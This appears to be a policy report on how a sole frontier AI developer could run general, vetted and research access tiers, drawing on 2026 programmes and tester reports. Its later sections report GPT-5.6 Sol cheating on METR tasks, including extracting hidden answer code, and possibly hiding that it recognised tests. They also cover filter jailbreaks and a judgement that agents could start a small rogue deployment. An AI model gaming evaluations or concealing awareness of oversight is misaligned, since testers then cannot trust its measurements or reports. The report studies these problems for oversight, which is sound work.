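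Shortly after the launch, Amazon researchers found another way around the filter, which led to the US government's June order against both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the bypass had exposed nothing new. Anthropic still retrained the filter, which now stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming.

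Account monitoring, the last layer, looks for patterns across many requests, which is why Anthropic keeps the 30 days of traffic. Some users won't accept this storage. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to evaluate Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored its secret test questions. A foreign ministry might also object to Anthropic storing its files.

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls the guardrails on hosted models only "modestly effective" and adds that skilled users can turn to open models instead. A working training limit would make open models a much less useful alternative, because they would be well behind, but it would not strengthen the guardrails. Anthropic also suspects that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. The developer can still make jailbreaks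 slow and expensive enough to notice, which is the standard Anthropic sets itself.

#### Who gets blocked by mistake

Anthropic reported at launch that filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) collects higher figures from outside testers. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, found that Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 on about 8% of its tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI, another tester, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. On a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

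These figures are compatible because the average depends on who is asking. Most people never trigger the filter, but a biology teacher may trigger it every day. If a sole developer published only the average, it would hide its failure to serve some users, who would have no other supplier. It should report wrongful blocks by subject, occupation and language.

### A billion requests a day

Suppose the sole developer receives a billion requests a day, and 1,000 of them, or one in a million, are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous requests stops 950 and misses 50. If it also wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, it blocks about a million of those, so only about one in a thousand blocked requests is dangerous.

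A single block is therefore very weak evidence against a user. If the developer closed accounts after one block, nearly all of those accounts would belong to innocent users. Its staff also could not check every case, because even at 200 cases per reviewer per day, the developer would need about 5,000 reviewers.

The developer can make the filter stricter or looser. The first and last rows below use invented but plausible settings to show what happens.

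| Share of dangerous requests caught | Share of harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests stopped | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.01% | 800 | 200 | 100,000 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 50 | 1 million |
| 99% | 1% | 990 | 10 | 10 million |

Moving from the loosest setting to the middle one stops 150 more dangerous requests and blocks 900,000 more harmless ones, or 6,000 for each extra dangerous request stopped. Moving from the middle to the strictest stops only 40 more dangerous requests and blocks another 9 million harmless ones, or 225,000 for each. The strictest setting might well be worth it to block help with a pandemic virus, but hardly to block help with defacing a website. The developer should therefore run separate filters for separate dangers and set the strictness of each according to the damage a missed request could do.

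If a weaker model answers blocked requests, most users who are wrongly blocked get a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so the developer can use a stricter setting. This is the best argument for Anthropic's substitution of Opus 4.8. It holds only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability, which the developer also has to test.

The example assumes that people ask once. An attacker who is blocked will try again, and if each try had an independent 5% chance of succeeding, 20 tries would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attackers do better because they learn from each failure. Monitoring helps, since 20 blocks on one account are much stronger evidence of an attack than one. But a toxicologist may also be blocked 20 times in a morning, so it makes sense for the developer to ask who the user is and direct honest users to vetting.

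The trade-off depends heavily on the share of requests that are dangerous, which nobody knows. If one request in ten million were dangerous, the middle setting would stop 95 dangerous requests a day and still block a million harmless ones.

### GPS as a deliberately weaker public service

The United States once deliberately made GPS less accurate for the public than for its military. From 1990, under a policy called Selective Availability, the Department of Defense added small errors to the civilian signal, mainly to its timing. A GPS receiver works out its position from the time that radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 30 metres in a ten-millionth of a second, so tiny timing errors could put civilian positions off by up to about 100 metres. Military receivers had keys that removed the error.

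Civilians soon found a way around the deliberate errors in the GPS signal. A receiver at a known location can measure the error and broadcast a correction to others nearby. The US Coast Guard did this for ships, correcting errors that the Department of Defense was adding. The policy also hindered the military. Many American troops carried civilian receivers in the 1991 Gulf War, so the Department of Defense switched the errors off for a time.

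President Bill Clinton ended Selective Availability on 1 May 2000. He cited the benefits to civilian and commercial users worldwide, and said that the military could now deny the signal in a particular region when security required it. The government therefore no longer needed to degrade the service everywhere.

The comparison with AI holds only in part. Anyone who knows their true position can correct a GPS error, but a user can't recover a missing ability from a weak model's wrong answers, so a weaker AI service might protect people for longer. But Selective Availability made GPS less accurate for hikers as much as for hostile armies, and a uniformly weaker public model would likewise be worse at translation and medical advice as well as at weapons. Filtering by subject is closer to the regional denial that replaced Selective Availability.

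In 1996 the government announced that it intended to drop Selective Availability within ten years, and that from 2000 the president would decide each year whether to keep it. A sole developer could set a similar review date for every filter in the general tier, so that a restriction lapses unless someone can show that it still blocks access to a dangerous ability.

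## Vetting firms for stronger capabilities

A filter in the general tier works only from the request, so it cannot reliably distinguish a security engineer from an intruder. In a trusted tier, the developer investigates an organisation in advance, relaxes some safeguards for a stated kind of work, and monitors how the organisation uses the extra access.

Nearly all the evidence on vetting comes from cybersecurity, where Anthropic and OpenAI ran large vetting programmes in 2026. Vetting is probably easier there than in most fields, because security testers hold recognised certificates and get public credit for the flaws they find. A developer vetting biologists would need other evidence, such as laboratory licences, and an international developer would need evidence it could check in every country.

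### From application to review

The developer first has to check who is applying. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which took its present form on 6 October 2026, asks individuals for a passport or similar document and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Organisations can also apply for Red Team Access, which lets them attack systems with the owner's permission. Specialized Access covers the same work on critical systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks.

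Applicants then describe their purpose, and those who want Red Team Access must prove that they already do such work. A testing firm can point to a recent credit in the public register of software flaws. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Approval covers only the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and a firm that wants to serve customers needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves, which could give all of a firm's customers access when only the firm has been vetted.

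An honest applicant with poor security is also a danger, because anyone who steals its login gets the same capabilities. For Defense Access, Anthropic requires a second proof of identity at login and new API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December it will require phishing-resistant login methods and ban long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Applicants only have to attest that they meet these requirements. A sole developer would have more to lose from a theft, so it could send inspectors to applicants for its highest tier.

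The developer also limits which capabilities it unlocks and for how many people. Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access at 25. An organisation that goes over its cap in the API console loses the special access entirely until it is back within the limit. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. The filters on other subjects stay on, as with Mythos 5.

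Anthropic keeps records of use, as it does with Fable 5, but exempts some organisations. These records are especially sensitive because they may describe security flaws that a member has not yet fixed. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store them in cloud systems they control, and a sole developer would probably have to offer foreign banks and power companies a similar option.

Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. But a company can change owners, or lose the team that justified its application, without breaking any policy. A sole developer should therefore give every approval an end date and require companies to reapply.

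Vetting also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. While they wait, applicants can use a lower tier if they already qualify for it, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. A sole developer should adopt both rules.

### Which defenders come first

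A developer with more applicants than it can vet must prioritize among them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes "differential access", shaping access to advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. It describes three approaches. Under Promote Access, the developer spreads low-risk capabilities widely and encourages defenders to adopt them. Under Manage Access, it offers riskier capabilities in tiers, with identity checks and monitoring. Under Deny by Default, it gives the most dangerous capabilities to only a few defenders.

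To choose among these approaches, the developer follows six steps:

1. Measure the model's cyber capabilities.
2. Set a specific goal for the access programme.
3. Assess the defenders who could meet the goal, and select some.
4. Settle on Promote Access, Manage Access or Deny by Default.
5. Plan the organisational side, such as early access and technical support.
6. Build the technical controls.

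The institute suggests measuring a model's skill on a UK government scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The highest score in any area counts, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is rated 5. The goal should be narrow, because one as broad as "reduce flaws in open-source software" could justify admitting almost anyone in the field. A goal of catching flaws while programmers are still writing the code would narrow the candidates to those programmers and the makers of their tools.

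The institute judges defenders on two qualities. Maturity is how secure an organisation is and how well it can use AI tools. Criticality is how much the organisation's failure would harm others. Combining the two gives three groups that deserve priority.

| Group | Criticality | Maturity | Example | Suitable help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone defenders | High | High | Maker of a major operating system | The strongest tools, used early on its own products |
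| Low-maturity critical actors | High | Low | Power or water company | Simpler tools, and protection through its suppliers |
| Force multipliers | Lower | High | Independent security researcher | Supervised access for finding flaws in shared software |

Access is easiest to justify for keystone defenders, because one repair to an operating system protects everyone who installs the update. Independent researchers are numerous and hard to supervise, so the institute expects them to be among the first to lose access if a model suddenly becomes much more capable.

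Power and water companies have the greatest need but are the hardest to help. Much of their equipment is decades old and isolated from outside networks, and few of them employ AI specialists. These companies may not need the most dangerous capabilities. *Asymmetry by Design* examines five attacks or campaigns against infrastructure and attributes three to bad configuration and the other two mostly to the same cause. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, was vulnerable in 2021 because its remote access did not require a second proof of identity. A model that invents new attacks would have done little for Colonial, but one that checks settings might have helped, and a developer could offer that in the general tier. It makes sense to identify the weakest capability that would do an applicant's job before deciding whether the applicant deserves a stronger one.

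### Glasswing, Trusted Access and Daybreak

Anthropic itself chose the first organisations to receive Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, for defensive work only. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After the research preview, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million received.

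Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members on 2 June. They came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations, which the original group had largely lacked. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October, Anthropic began moving Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier.

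OpenAI relied more on applications. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks for individuals and a few partner organisations. By 14 April, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wanted to use objective criteria because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". A sole developer could not avoid making that decision, which is a good reason to publish its criteria and leave its staff little discretion in the lower tiers.

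OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) illustrates the access levels with a known flaw in popular web software. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an attack that used the flaw. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the attack and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, prepared the live attack and tested it on a practice system.

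Anthropic makes its tiers by changing the filters around one model, while OpenAI also trained a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The first version was mainly more willing to help than GPT-5.5. The June version was also more skilled, and turned known flaws into working attacks in 39.5% of cases on one test, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. A sole developer that trained a separate model like this would have a second dangerous set of weights to test and guard, but its public model would be less dangerous if the safeguards failed.

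OpenAI then grouped its defensive work under the name Daybreak, which it announced on 11 May, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. By 22 June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) listed trusted-access partnerships with six countries and with EU institutions. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained for cybersecurity. Red also covers some offensive work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

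### Many flaws found, few repaired

The vetted users soon found more flaws than anyone could repair. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, and that most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

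Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The scan turned up 6,202 possible flaws that the model rated as serious. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

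Security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Later data was not much more reassuring. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger almost five months after the launch. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 were fixed. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data about software flaws, but the numbers come from Anthropic's records.

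The low repair rate seems to apply mainly to Anthropic's scans of open-source code, and it is a poor guide to what partners repaired in their own products. Organisations that own their code can act faster. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's scanning product repaired more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7. A trusted tier will therefore do more good if it favours people who can change the code over people who can only report problems. Some of the benefit may not require a trusted tier, since Opus 4.7 is on general sale.

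OpenAI reported much larger totals in June. Its Codex Security tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, people had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and automated checks had classed more than 500,000 as fixed. In April, OpenAI had counted just over 3,000 fixes for serious flaws, so most of the 500,000 were probably minor. None of these totals measure how often members misused their access or lost a login, which a sole developer would need to know before admitting more members.

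### How many logins the developer can afford to trust

Suppose criminals take over one in every 10,000 logins each year. If the developer admits 40 organisations with 200 users each, it issues 8,000 logins and should expect 0.8 thefts a year. If it admits 5,000 such organisations, it issues a million logins and should expect 100 thefts a year.

| Organisations | Users in each | Logins | Expected thefts a year |
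|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 8,000 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 25 | 125,000 | 12.5 |
| 100,000 | 25 | 2,500,000 | 250 |

If login thefts are independent, even the smallest programme has about a 55% chance of at least one in a year. With 5,000 organisations, the developer should expect one every three or four days and would have to plan for them as routine events.

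A cap of 25 users, like the one on Specialized Access, cuts the expected number of stolen logins among 5,000 organisations from 100 to 12.5. Short-lived keys reduce how many stolen logins work at any one time. If thieves could use each of the 100 stolen logins for 30 days, about eight would work at any moment, compared with about two if each expired after seven days.

The one-in-10,000 rate is only an assumption. Real thieves would target the most useful logins, so a short list of famous members might suffer more thefts per login than a long list of obscure ones. But each admission still adds risk, and if the most important defenders join first, each one probably brings less benefit than the last.

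Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber capabilities. The last row of the table suggests why a developer could not safely give that many users direct access to its most dangerous model, even with tight caps.

### Testing for others without handing over the capability

*Asymmetry by Design* describes a possible solution, which it calls Scheme D. The operator of a very capable system, which might be a government, lets hardly anyone use it. When another organisation asks, the operator's own staff use the system to attack that organisation as a hostile state might, then show it where its defences failed. A hospital, for example, would learn about its own weaknesses without receiving a tool for attacking others. The institute places the scheme under Deny by Default, as a way to give defenders some benefit from a capability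 that is too dangerous to share.

Scheme D would suit a sole developer because it needs few logins and could serve organisations that would fail the security checks. It would also give the developer's staff a list of weaknesses in the world's hospitals, banks and power grids. Some governments would refuse to let an international body attack their power grid, even as a test. The developer could run the model inside the client's own secure facility, or delete the findings after delivering them, but the client would still have to trust the developer's staff. The staff could also test only a limited number of systems a year.

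Companies already sell more limited forms of access. Since 21 August, Anthropic has let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic reasons that the risk is greatest when a malicious user can steer the model directly. Under OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, security firms can build OpenAI's models into their products, or have trained staff use them for customers, who receive only the results.

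These products can reach far more organisations than a trusted tier, but a list of unfixed flaws could still help an attacker. The developer has to confirm that the customer owns the code it submits, particularly since anyone can copy open-source code and present it as their own.

### When the US government began choosing the users

In June 2026 the US government took part in choosing which customers could use a new model. President Trump had signed an order that month inviting companies to submit models for government testing before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

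On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but, at the government's request, released it to only about 20 customers. Two weeks earlier, a government order had led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) described the 20 as customers the administration had approved, whereas OpenAI said it had shared its partners' participation with the government. OpenAI objected to making this process the long-term default, arguing that it kept the best tools from users and developers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding company by company with no law, process or oversight.

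Quartz (2026), covering Sol's wider launch in July, called the arrangement a "government-curated access list" that went beyond the voluntary order. Later that month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said officials now decided which companies and entities could use the latest models. A White House official denied that the White House approved private companies' releases. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) reported that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval.

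Companies on the "trusted partner" list got access to advanced models before the public. By September membership was one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, but firms did not know how to get it. The government had finished its framework for testing models in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

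It is unclear whether the White House list still controls early access in December, but the government still helps review every application for Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest tier. Anthropic mentions no government role in the two lower tiers, and it publishes the evidence it wants from applicants. A firm seeking Red Team Access can therefore prepare an application and tell roughly why it might fail, which firms hoping to join the White House list could not do.

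A government may have good reasons to keep some of its criteria secret, since a spy could use them to write a convincing application. But it could publish the form, the deadline and the minimum requirements without revealing how it detects spies. A sole developer should publish at least these and record who made each decision, because officials from member states will press it to admit companies from their own countries.

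### Do trusted tiers favour big companies?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a source of competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and for a time they had a model that competing start-ups could not buy. Early access also gives firms experience that customers may look for in a supplier. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that badly designed tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders and might even lead to lawsuits.

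Still, Anthropic had strong reasons to start with large firms in April. It thought other companies would soon have similar models and might release them without adequate safeguards. If attackers would get these abilities within a year, it was better for the makers of operating systems and browsers to search their code first. A fair lottery among security firms would have left more computers exposed. Large firms could also meet the security requirements immediately, whereas Anthropic would have had to help many small firms meet them.

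The urgency would be lower under a sole developer because, if the treaty worked, no rival could release an equally capable model in six months. Defenders would have longer to prepare, and the developer would have more time to vet small firms. A start-up that the developer refused would also be at a disadvantage for longer. Both considerations favour wider admission than Glasswing first offered, although a leak of the weights could suddenly restore the urgency.

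Lowering requirements for small firms would be a poor remedy because thieves would target the weakest member. Anthropic instead accepts different kinds of proof. A testing firm without a major accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or test report. The firm still needs the same security controls, so the developer could help by paying for secure devices as well as usage. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, but a small firm can't use credits to pay for background checks.

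The developer could also let large firms protect their products without giving them a commercial advantage. A company that makes an operating system needs early access to repair its own product, but not to get a head start in selling AI security services. Anthropic already approves internal and external use separately, so a sole developer could open internal use to the most critical firms first, then open external use to every qualified security firm on the same day. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests a 90-day window in which major software makers could search their own systems with a new tool. A sole developer could adopt a similar window and forbid those firms to sell services based on the model until it ends.

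## Giving researchers and safety testers deeper access

Safety testers need different access from firms in the trusted tier, such as security firms, which want a model to do more of their work. Testers are trying to find out what the model could do for a malicious user, whether its safeguards hold and why it behaves as it does.

To measure a model's dangerous abilities, outside testers need a version without safeguards, just as the developer's own testers do. By fine-tuning the model, they can learn what a thief could get out of it with a little extra training. By examining the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, they may find that its stated reasoning was not its real reasoning. Details of its training help them judge whether it solved a problem or had already seen the solution.

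A monopoly makes this access more important, because testers now use comparisons between companies' models. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but its measurements were too uncertain to rely on. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. A sole developer's newest model would have no rival to compare it with, and the treaty would forbid researchers from training one.

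### What researchers asked for

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, studied what access safety researchers use and what they lack. They collected 66 papers, 30 from five AI organisations and 36 that cited those 30, and recorded how each team accessed the model it studied. They also interviewed 12 researchers.

Of the 37 papers from private firms, 26 studied models that the researchers' own organisation had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers did, while ten used models that anyone could download and five used an API. None of the 19 papers on alignment, which means making models behave as people intend, relied on an API. Researchers who wanted to change a model either worked for its maker or settled for a downloadable one. Under a training limit, downloadable models would fall further behind the most advanced ones and become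 less useful for this research.

The study's search started from the organisations' own papers, so the results probably overstate how many researchers have inside access. The search also ended in April 2023, before agents became common. But the study's five categories of access still describe what a tester might request.

| Category | What the researcher can do | Research that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
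| Sampling | Send automated requests, and see how likely the model was to choose each word | Nearly all; word probabilities matter most for robustness, or resistance to hostile and unusual inputs |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further, with examples or rewards | Alignment and robustness |
| Inspecting | Read the weights and the numbers computed for a given input | Interpretability, which tries to explain how a model works inside |
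| Modifying | Change those numbers, for instance by switching off one part of the model | Interpretability |
| Background ("meta") | Study the training data, earlier snapshots, and related models of other sizes | Alignment and evaluation |

Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access had limited which projects they could take on. Eight complained that APIs came with too little information about the models. Bucknall and Trager give the example of a researcher who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, and learned after publication that the model had probably never been trained that way.

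Evaluators could still learn a lot by sending requests and reading the answers, though interviewees expected this to become inadequate as models improved. Interpretability researchers needed by far the deepest access, but in 2023 one interviewee doubted that any of their methods was mature enough to support confident claims about safety. A sole developer should check how far the methods have come since then before it risks exposing a model's internal workings.

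Bucknall and Trager recommend a separate "research API" with these features:

- information about each model's size, training data and fine-tuning
- word probabilities, and control over how the model chooses among words
- old versions that stay available after new ones arrive
- fine-tuning, with an explanation of how the developer carries it out
- families of related models that differ in size or training

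Providing old model versions would cost a sole developer little, and without them nobody could repeat an earlier experiment. Families of models in different sizes would cost more. Researchers use them to find the size at which an ability appears. Only the developer could legally train the larger models in a family, so it would have to plan the family before training began.

Some of this information would also help anyone trying to copy the model. Bucknall and Trager note that even a model's size can give others a target. They therefore suggest giving each project the least access it needs and keeping the most sensitive forms for trusted researchers.

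### Working a request through RUSI's matrix

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI paper by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), offers a way to judge the security side of such a request. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each threat. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, "medium" means it clearly helps, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. The ratings draw on published research, known incidents and the views of 39 experts, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project, which left out government testers.

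Four kinds of access matter most here. A dash means that the matrix gives no rating.

| Threat | Sending requests | Reading internal workings | Altering the model | Seeing training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Learning enough to build a similar one | Low | Medium | – | High |
| Tampering with the model | – | – | High | Medium |
| Getting round safeguards | High | Medium | High | Low |
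| Use in a real attack | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Stolen logins | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts its purpose | Medium | – | High | – |

A developer has to judge how much danger a tester's access adds to what others can already do, and the ratings don't show this. For example, sending requests is rated "high" for getting round safeguards because jailbreaks work through requests, but any member of the public with an account could try this too.

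Suppose a university team wants to know how many training examples it takes to remove a model's refusals about dangerous viruses. The developer also needs the answer before it offers fine-tuning to hospitals and health ministries. Fine-tuning counts as altering the model, so the request starts with four "high" ratings.

Two risks of deeper access, tampering and lingering access, are easy to address. Tampering is most dangerous when the altered model reaches other users, and it can't reach them if the team trains a separate copy in a sandbox on the developer's machines. To prevent lingering access, the developer can issue logins that expire after, say, 60 days and delete the altered copies on the same date.

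The other two are harder to reduce, because a successful experiment produces a model that will help with dangerous viruses. The developer could restrict the team to a fixed list of questions and have software score the answers, so that the researchers see how often the model complied but not the instructions it gave. For the "medium" threats, Hurel and colleagues suggest measures such as physical security keys, activity logs, staff screening and a duty to report breaches. With these measures in place, the developer could reasonably grant access.

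The matrix has no column for the harm that could result from denying researchers access. If 50 fine-tuning examples are enough to remove a model's refusals and nobody finds out, the developer may sell fine-tuning to thousands of customers, believing it is safe. Whoever decides on an access request should estimate that harm as well as the security risk.

Hurel and colleagues also want testers to report dangerous abilities to the developer within a set number of hours. A sole developer could withhold these reports, so testers should also send them to an outside body.

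### What outside testers get now

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) contains the most explicit promises of access. Companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must give independent evaluators adequate access, which may include a model's internal workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has defined how much access is adequate.

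Signatories can skip outside evaluation if they can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts, or if the model is as safe as an earlier one that has passed. For the second exemption, the new model must create no materially different danger, score at most negligibly higher on relevant tests, and have no known features that would materially raise the risk. A sole developer's strongest new model would rarely qualify for this exemption, since it is built to outperform the last one. The first exemption is riskier under a monopoly, because a developer that sets the security requirements for testers could make them so strict that nobody meets them.

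OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails to test, along with the model's unedited reasoning and answers to questions about risk. The test showed that deep access doesn't guarantee a clear measurement. METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, and in one task it extracted hidden code that revealed the answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence range from 13 to 11,400 hours.

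METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so open and that OpenAI had caught and reported similar incidents. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another testing group, found mentions of being tested far less often in Sol's transcripts than in GPT-5.5's. Sol may recognise tests less often, or it may recognise them and leave this out of its reasoning. Transcripts alone can't show which is true, but studying the model's internal workings might.

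Testers don't all get the same access. In mid-2026, Apollo had no access to a version of Anthropic's Fable without its filters on frontier AI work. A tester in this position can study the filters but can hardly measure how well the model does AI research, which is one of the abilities a sole developer would most need to watch.

Tests tied to a release also miss models that a developer uses only internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. A sole developer might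 keep its strongest model in-house for years, so it should accept regular inspections whether or not it plans a release.

#### Audits inside secure enclaves

Testers also have secrets to protect, and a government would guard questions based on classified knowledge of weapons even more closely than the ARC Prize Foundation guarded its reasoning test.

A secure enclave could protect both the developer's model and the tester's questions. It is a sealed part of a computer's hardware that hides data even from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running. The developer loads the model, the tester loads the questions, and both approve the program in advance. The enclave releases only the agreed results. Bucknall and Trager describe a related proposal from OpenMined, in which auditors write test code on a mock version of the system, then have it run remotely on the real one.

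Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves to protect against theft and accidental exposure, but they don't describe an audit that used one, so a sole developer should treat the method as promising and try it on an older model first. Enclaves work best for fixed sets of questions. Much of the best testing starts when a tester notices something odd, but following it up in an enclave would require approval for a new program.

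### Government testers

Governments can test for dangers that private groups know little about, such as nuclear weapons design. According to Hurel and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements.

Under the American system, the 30-day preview in the June 2026 order is voluntary. The testing framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it in September, so outsiders could not tell what a model had to pass.

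The EU can compel access. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the maker of a general-purpose model. If these don't settle whether the maker is complying, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses can be fined.

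Neither arrangement would automatically cover a sole developer. International organisations usually have legal immunity from national courts and regulators, so the EU might be unable to fine this one. The founding treaty would need its own version of Article 92, with a penalty that matters to the developer, such as a ban on releasing the model until the testers have access.

#### The dispute over who tests first

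In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Politico reported the request, citing a senior US official and another unnamed source, and Deccan Chronicle carried Reuters' account in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The White House reportedly wanted to ensure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the UK AI Security Institute.

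The US had dropped the request by 11 October, if a Telegraph report is right. The Straits Times carried the news in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), another Reuters story. Reuters received no immediate reply from Trump's representatives or the companies.

The White House's security argument had some merit. If a model can find flaws in software, the first government to test it gets a head start on repairing its own systems or attacking someone else's. But every other government can make the same argument. Britain is one of America's closest allies, and states that distrust each other would probably fight harder over the order of testing. A sole developer should therefore open each model to all approved government testers on the same day.

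### Who picks the testers, who pays and who may publish

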